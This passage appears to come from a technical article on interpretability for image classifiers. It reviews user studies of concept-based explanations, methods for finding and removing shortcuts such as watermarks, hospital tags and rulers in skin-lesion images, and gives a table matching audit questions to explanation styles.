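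Elisha and colleagues measured understanding in a different way in their study of ConEx. Their 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five sets of example pictures, all for the same class. They also decided whether each set showed a recognisable concept and, if so, described it in one or two words. Every participant saw explanations from ConEx, ACE and another concept-based method, MCD:

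| Measure | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The last two rows compare the meanings of people's descriptions using GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers. Ideally, people describe the same concept similarly and different concepts differently. ConEx did best on all four measures, and its lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant.

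Participants judged MCD's concepts recognisable at least as often as ACE's but matched far fewer of them correctly, so judging a concept recognisable does not mean a person can recognise it. The match rates are hard to compare with guessing because participants could choose up to three of the five sets. Someone who always chose three at random would include the right one 60% of the time.

ConEx also had an advantage because its concepts start from words, so people should find them easy to recognise and describe even if the classifier makes little use of them. The study is therefore good evidence that people understand what ConEx's concepts depict, but not that they understand the classifier. It also had no heatmap group, so it can't show whether people learn more from ConEx than from a heatmap.

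In another part of the research, participants rated sets of ConEx concepts from ten classes on a ten-point scale. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for correspondence to the class. Participants did not rate any other method for comparison. An explanation could even score higher on correspondence by hiding a fault in the model, since people would probably give a lower rating to a list of horse concepts that included a source tag the model relied on.

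Ramaswamy and colleagues studied what it takes to recognise the parts of a concept explanation and to use it. Participants selected the concepts they saw in a photo, and the interface used their choices to calculate scores for four classes. This task shows how much effort a long list of concepts takes, which a simple rating could miss. Participants also weighed simplicity (fewer concepts) against correctness (how often the explanation leads to the model's answer). However, the explanation and the model agreed on every photo in the first part of the study, so that part couldn't test whether people would notice a wrong explanation.

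### When examples alone work better

In the utility benchmark, people without explanations still see pictures with the model's predictions, which can be a good way to learn about a model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) made this the main comparison. Its 240 participants tried to identify which attributes a model relied on. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score people's understanding directly.

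In one study, simply comparing pictures and predictions worked better than concept-based explanations. Counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the model's prediction, worked about as well as the simple comparison overall and helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

This negative result is important because it comes from researchers who were not promoting a new concept method. It came out before CRAFT and the border study, so it doesn't show that CRAFT or CRP would have failed the same test. But it does mean that outperforming heatmaps is not a sufficient test of a concept method. The border study compared CRP only with heatmaps. A group that saw the model's predictions with and without the border might have learned more than any of the study's groups, and because a border is easy to add and remove, this comparison would have required no explanation method.

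Sixt and colleagues' finding also fits some of the results on CRAFT's benchmark. People who studied ACE's concepts for the foxes had a utility of 0.78, well below that of people who saw only pictures and predictions. Interpreting concepts takes attention, which may be wasted if the concepts don't capture the differences that matter.

### Correcting the model

To correct a model, people must identify a bad concept and then fix it effectively. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested both steps with six users. It used concept bottleneck models, which first score a set of concepts and then calculate the label from those scores alone. A concept can therefore be deleted directly, which is harder in the ordinary networks that CRP and CRAFT explain.

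The users looked through each model's concepts and removed any that seemed spurious. One model, PIP-Net, represents its concepts with patches from training pictures, while the other, Post-hoc CBM, uses words. One of the two datasets was Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers measured accuracy on the group of pictures where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land, because a model that relies on the background will usually fail there:

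| Accuracy on the worst group | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| After removing concepts | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| After removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| After removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse on average, with large differences between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because Post-hoc CBM has only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net. A model with few concepts may have little left to rely on after losing its main shortcut.

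Ordinary retraining could bring the shortcut back in another form. Three of the original Post-hoc CBM's top five concepts for waterbirds were "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After these were removed and the model was retrained on the same data, the top five included "sea" and "water" instead. The users had correctly identified the problem, but using the background still helped the model classify the training pictures.

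CBDebug, the method Enouen and Galhotra propose, changes how much each training picture counts as well. It measures how strongly each removed concept appears in every picture, then gives more weight to pictures where the usual link between concept and label does not hold, such as a picture of a waterbird on grass. It also mixes images of the removed concepts into some of the other pictures. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, though results for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds varied widely.

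The researchers also replaced the users with a language model that judged each of Post-hoc CBM's concepts. With CBDebug, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift, similar to the results with human users. Recognising "beach" as a poor reason to call something a waterbird takes little expertise, but telling a shortcut from a real sign of disease in a medical model could require years of training. Neither these six sessions nor the tests with machine-learning experts show how well doctors would do it.

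## Finding and confirming a shortcut

A developer who suspects a shortcut can combine all three styles of explanation. Suppose someone is checking the invented network's "horse" label. The audit has five steps, and it can sometimes end early:

1. Make heatmaps for many pictures of the class and look for relevance outside the object. Here the hurdle accounts for 1 of the 4 points. If erasing the hurdles from a sample of pictures hardly changes the scores, the developer can stop worrying about hurdles. Maps with nothing suspicious on them are not a good reason to stop, because the shortcut may lie on the object itself.
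2. Add up each channel's relevance within the suspicious region. "Vertical bar" has all of it in this case. If hundreds of channels share the relevance, it is better to go straight to step 5 and edit the pictures.
3. Look at reference images for the top channels, some chosen by relevance and some by activation. If both sets show part of a horse, such as legs visible through the hurdle, the region was a false alarm and the audit can stop.
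4. Run the whole dataset through the network to see where else these channels are active, then use relevance to find out which classes depend on them. "Vertical bar" may also respond to gates and fences. Someone who only has to report the fault can skip this step, but someone who plans to delete the channel can't.
5. Change something and run the network again. Erasing the hurdle lowers the "horse" score from 4 to 3, and pasting a hurdle into an empty field raises it from 0 to 1. The audit can end when such changes, over many pictures, move the score clearly more than control edits of the same size.

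Removing a real shortcut doesn't always change the label. Without the hurdle, the network still predicts "horse" if the strongest rival class scores 2, but not if it scores 3.5. An audit should therefore report both how much the score changes and how often the label changes.

A background concept alone can also be enough to preserve a label. Canizales and colleagues search for minimal sets of concepts and count which sets recur across a collection of pictures. For some pictures of ships, keeping only "harbour" preserved the label. This is a warning sign of a shortcut, but the "harbour" direction comes from captions processed by CLIP and may partly represent the ships that usually appear in harbours.

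### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues carried out most of these steps on a picture labelled "safe" by a version of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. Someone who overlooked the watermark could easily have mistaken the band for part of the safe's door.

The researchers then ranked one layer's channels by their relevance within the band. The top six were channels 203, 361, 483, 454, 414 and 486. The pictures that most strongly activated these channels suggested white strokes in general, while the pictures in which the channels were most relevant suggested the white strokes of written characters.

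To measure the effect, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the model's confidence in its top four classes. The channels contributed to the prediction "safe" but did not determine it. The researchers conclude that the model also relies on other features and works correctly on safes without watermarks.

The experiment supports the claim about other features, at least for this picture. It doesn't show that the model works correctly on other safes, since the remaining features could include more shortcuts. The layer has 512 channels, and some of the other 492 may still have carried traces of the watermark. Painting out the watermark and adding it to pictures of other objects would be a more direct test.

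After finding one suspicious heatmap, the researchers looked for other classes in which channel 361 was relevant. They found similar watermarks on the dataset's pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and CRP's maps located the channel's relevance on the characters. Some of these watermarks are hard to see, which may be why nobody had removed the pictures.

Channel 361 is also the white-stroke channel that the model uses for puma whiskers and spiders' webs. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting it could harm predictions for such classes, though they don't measure the harm. They suggest correcting only the classes affected by the shortcut.

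Suppose the invented network also had a class "gate" with a weight of 2 for "vertical bar", and a picture of a gate activated that channel at 3. Deleting the channel would lower the "gate" score from 6 to 0. Setting only the channel's "horse" weight to zero would remove the hurdle's contribution to "horse" and leave "gate" at 6. Changing one class's weight is easy in the last layer, where every class has its own weights. Channel 361 is in an earlier layer whose weights all the classes share, so correcting one class there takes more than changing a single number.

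### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The audit of the safe began with a picture that contained the watermark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a developer doesn't know which shortcut to look for and may have no picture that contains it. They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class.

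The researchers used no explanation method to establish which models relied on the shortcut. They added the signal to pictures that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the linked class. They considered a model to rely on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

They compared heatmaps using SSIM, the similarity measure that also appears in tests with randomised weights. A score of 1 means the maps are identical. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

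| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a picture with the tag, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a picture with the tag, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model's and normal model's maps of a picture without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

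The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they largely did so when the model ignored it too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal map for the normal model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses the tag, but not enough to conclude that it does. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred background, whether or not the shortcut was known.

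Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of pictures without the tag would not alert a developer to the problem, but their figures fit this conclusion poorly. All the methods except guided backpropagation scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity under the paper's own guide, so the two models' maps did differ. In practice, though, a developer usually has only one model and no normal version to compare it with. Interpreting these scores would also require knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are.

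When the researchers tested the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV, the study's concept method, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between the shortcut models and the normal ones. They interpret this as high similarity, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish that the models are highly similar.

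The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. For the models that relied on a shortcut, the median ratings were:

| What people saw | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
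|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, though the explanations may have raised some doubt among the others. People who didn't know about the shortcuts gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3 when they saw heatmaps or TCAV scores. When they saw influential training pictures instead, they gave both models a 3.

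The study did not include CRP, and participants in the black border study knew about the border in advance. It is therefore still unclear how well concept relevance helps people notice an unexpected shortcut.

A reply to this work found that explanations can contain signs of a shortcut that people don't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones for each of three artificial signals. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from their explanations, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60. On one set of simple computer-generated shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time with Integrated Gradients maps, even for pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the signal. On the other set, its accuracy was between 72% and 83%.

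However, the classifier had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut, so only an imagined human reader did not know about it. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues also found that pure-noise heatmaps scored at least 0.965 on all three of Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures, which is another reason not to interpret those scores on a fixed scale.

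### Scanning all the training predictions

A model usually learns a shortcut because it appears in the training pictures. Researchers can explain all of these pictures and look for patterns, so they don't have to pick a revealing one by luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with heatmaps when they found the source tags on horse photos. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) do it with concept relevance in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, using a method called Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX).

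PCX describes each prediction by a list $\nu$ of the relevances of all the channels in a layer. For each class, it fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the lists from the training pictures:

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the share of predictions in cluster $i$, $\mu_i$ is the cluster's centre and $\Sigma_i$ describes its spread. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of reaching the label. A new prediction is unusual if $p(\nu)$ is low, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts counted more or less than in that prototype.

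Suppose one prototype for "horse" in the invented network has relevances of 4, 1, 0 and −1. A new picture with a large fence and a barely visible horse has relevances of 1, 3, 0 and 0. Both lists add up to a score of 4, so the new picture's score looks normal. Subtracting the prototype's relevances from the picture's gives −3, +2, 0 and +1, so the network relied much less on the horse's body and much more on bars.

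In ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey watermark in Chinese that covered the whole picture. The researchers also found a cluster of unusual predictions for images of cats sitting in cartons, where the model used cat features as evidence for "carton". Looking only for unusual predictions would have missed the watermark, because a shortcut that affects much of a class looks normal. Auditors therefore need to examine prototypes as well as outliers.

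PCX also revealed a concept for blur that counted towards "Windsor tie", a class with many low-resolution training pictures. This is encouraging because blur was the signal that the methods in Adebayo and colleagues' study handled worst. But it is one example, and the PCX researchers didn't test whether people would notice the blur concept without being warned about it.

Dreyer and colleagues found relevance more useful than activation for detecting outliers. They modelled a group of related animal classes and measured how well PCX separated pictures of those classes from pictures of other classes in the same family. PCX scored between 71 and 83 on three networks with LRP relevance and between 54 and 58 with maximum activation, where 50 is chance. The outliers were other animals, so this result doesn't show how reliably PCX detects shortcuts.

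The user also has to choose the number of prototypes. With more prototypes, the cats in cartons got a separate one. The estimates of the prototypes' spread become unstable for classes with few pictures.

### Searching channels by meaning

With PCX, people still have to work out what each channel stands for. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate part of this work. SemanticLens takes the pictures that activate a channel most, crops them to the relevant area with CRP and passes them through a model such as CLIP. The average of the results, $\vartheta_k$, represents the meaning of channel $k$ and can be compared with text:

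$$a_k = \max_{t}\,\big[\cos(\vartheta_k, t) - \cos(\vartheta_k, t_0)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the text encoding of each concept in a list, and $t_0$ is the encoding of an empty text. If a channel's similarity is 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text, its score for "palm tree" is 0.08. The user writes one list of valid concepts and another of suspected shortcuts, and the method scores every channel against both. CRP then measures how much each channel contributes to the prediction of the class.

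The main advantage over TCAV comes from "unexpected" channels, which match neither list and show the user where to look for shortcuts that nobody listed. The researchers inspected such channels for the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 and found that they responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. The watermark channel was also relevant to the class "safe". Watermarks therefore affected "safe" in two different networks trained on ImageNet, which suggests that the problem should be fixed in the dataset.

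The researchers checked some of these links with generated pictures that contained no ox. The model's "ox" scores easily separated real pictures of oxen from pictures showing only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, with a separation score above 0.98 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When the pictures showed all three together, the separation score fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the model's top five labels for more than half of them, so testing the concepts only one at a time would have understated their influence.

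Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 more classes and found that the model used spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", in every one. How serious this is depends partly on which concepts the user counts as valid. The search also inherits CLIP's mistakes, and a person still has to interpret the unexpected channels.

### Correcting a melanoma classifier

The same study applied SemanticLens to a VGG-16 trained to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. To interpret the channels, the researchers used a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin lesions. They found channels for legitimate signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, but also for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "other", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

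Two corrections each improved accuracy on test pictures without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. One zeroed 40 of the 512 channels in the layer before the output. The other removed training pictures that contained the artefacts, pasted artefacts onto the remaining pictures at random, and retrained the network.

Only retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to artefacts, although the earlier results suggested that either correction was enough. The researchers tested both corrections by adding rulers, plasters or a reddish tint to clean test pictures. The network with 40 channels removed was only slightly less sensitive to these artefacts than the original, and the red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%.

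This is probably because other channels also carried information about the artefacts. Removing the channels that best match a concept does not necessarily remove the concept, just as a bird classifier could still use "sea" and "water" after "beach" and "lake" were deleted. By contrast, pasting artefacts at random breaks the link between the artefact and the diagnosis in the training data.

The direction of the red tint's effect is puzzling. Red skin counted towards "other", so adding red should have made the network more likely to label non-melanoma pictures correctly. The tint may also have changed the colour of the lesions, in which case the test measured more than the network's response to red skin.

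### Automating the search

Two studies from 2026 try to reduce human inspection. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* uses AI agents to review sparse autoencoder features from chest X-rays. The classifier is meant to detect a collapsed lung, but every such case in its training data also has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. For each feature, an agent sees a row of X-rays with the most active patches highlighted and gives a rating from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious).

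One of the study's prompts mentions the drains and lists other possible shortcuts, such as image borders and text, so the agent starts with more information than an auditor who suspects nothing. The agent also judges a feature by where it is active, which in a transformer may not be where the evidence is.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to find shortcuts in vision transformers without human labelling. It maps how concepts inside the model depend on one another, identifies the concept for the class and then looks for spurious concepts that the model connects with it. Its examples include "freight car" and "hummingbird". It defines a spurious feature as one that the model relies on but that rarely appears with the class in an unbiased environment. This would cover source tags on horse photos, but someone still has to decide what an unbiased collection of pictures would contain.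 Hurdles, for instance, are common at riding competitions but rare in fields.

### Which explanation to start with

The best starting point depends on the question, and each style has a typical error that a further check can reveal:

| Question | Start with | Likely error | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the evidence for this label? | Heatmap | Assuming that the map also shows which property of the region mattered | Change the region's colour, texture and shape separately |
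| Does the model use a tag that I already suspect? | Heatmaps of pictures with the tag | Blaming a tag that is bright on the map but has no effect | Remove the tag, and add it to pictures of other classes |
| What does this channel detect? | Activation analysis | Choosing too narrow a name, such as "hurdle" for vertical bars | Predict the channel's response to new pictures, such as garden fences |
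| Which properties counted in this prediction? | Localised concept explanation | Trusting the score of a channel that mixes several properties | Edit one property in the picture and compare the change in the score |
| Where else could this shortcut cause errors? | Activation analysis of the whole dataset | Including classes where the channel responds but has no effect | Measure the channel's relevance for each class |
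| Is there a shortcut that nobody suspects? | Concept relevance for all the training predictions | Treating a common shortcut as normal behaviour | Inspect typical predictions as well as unusual ones |
| Did deleting the channels remove the shortcut? | Localised concept explanation of the corrected model | Overlooking other channels that carry the same information | Add the shortcut to clean pictures and measure the change in accuracy |
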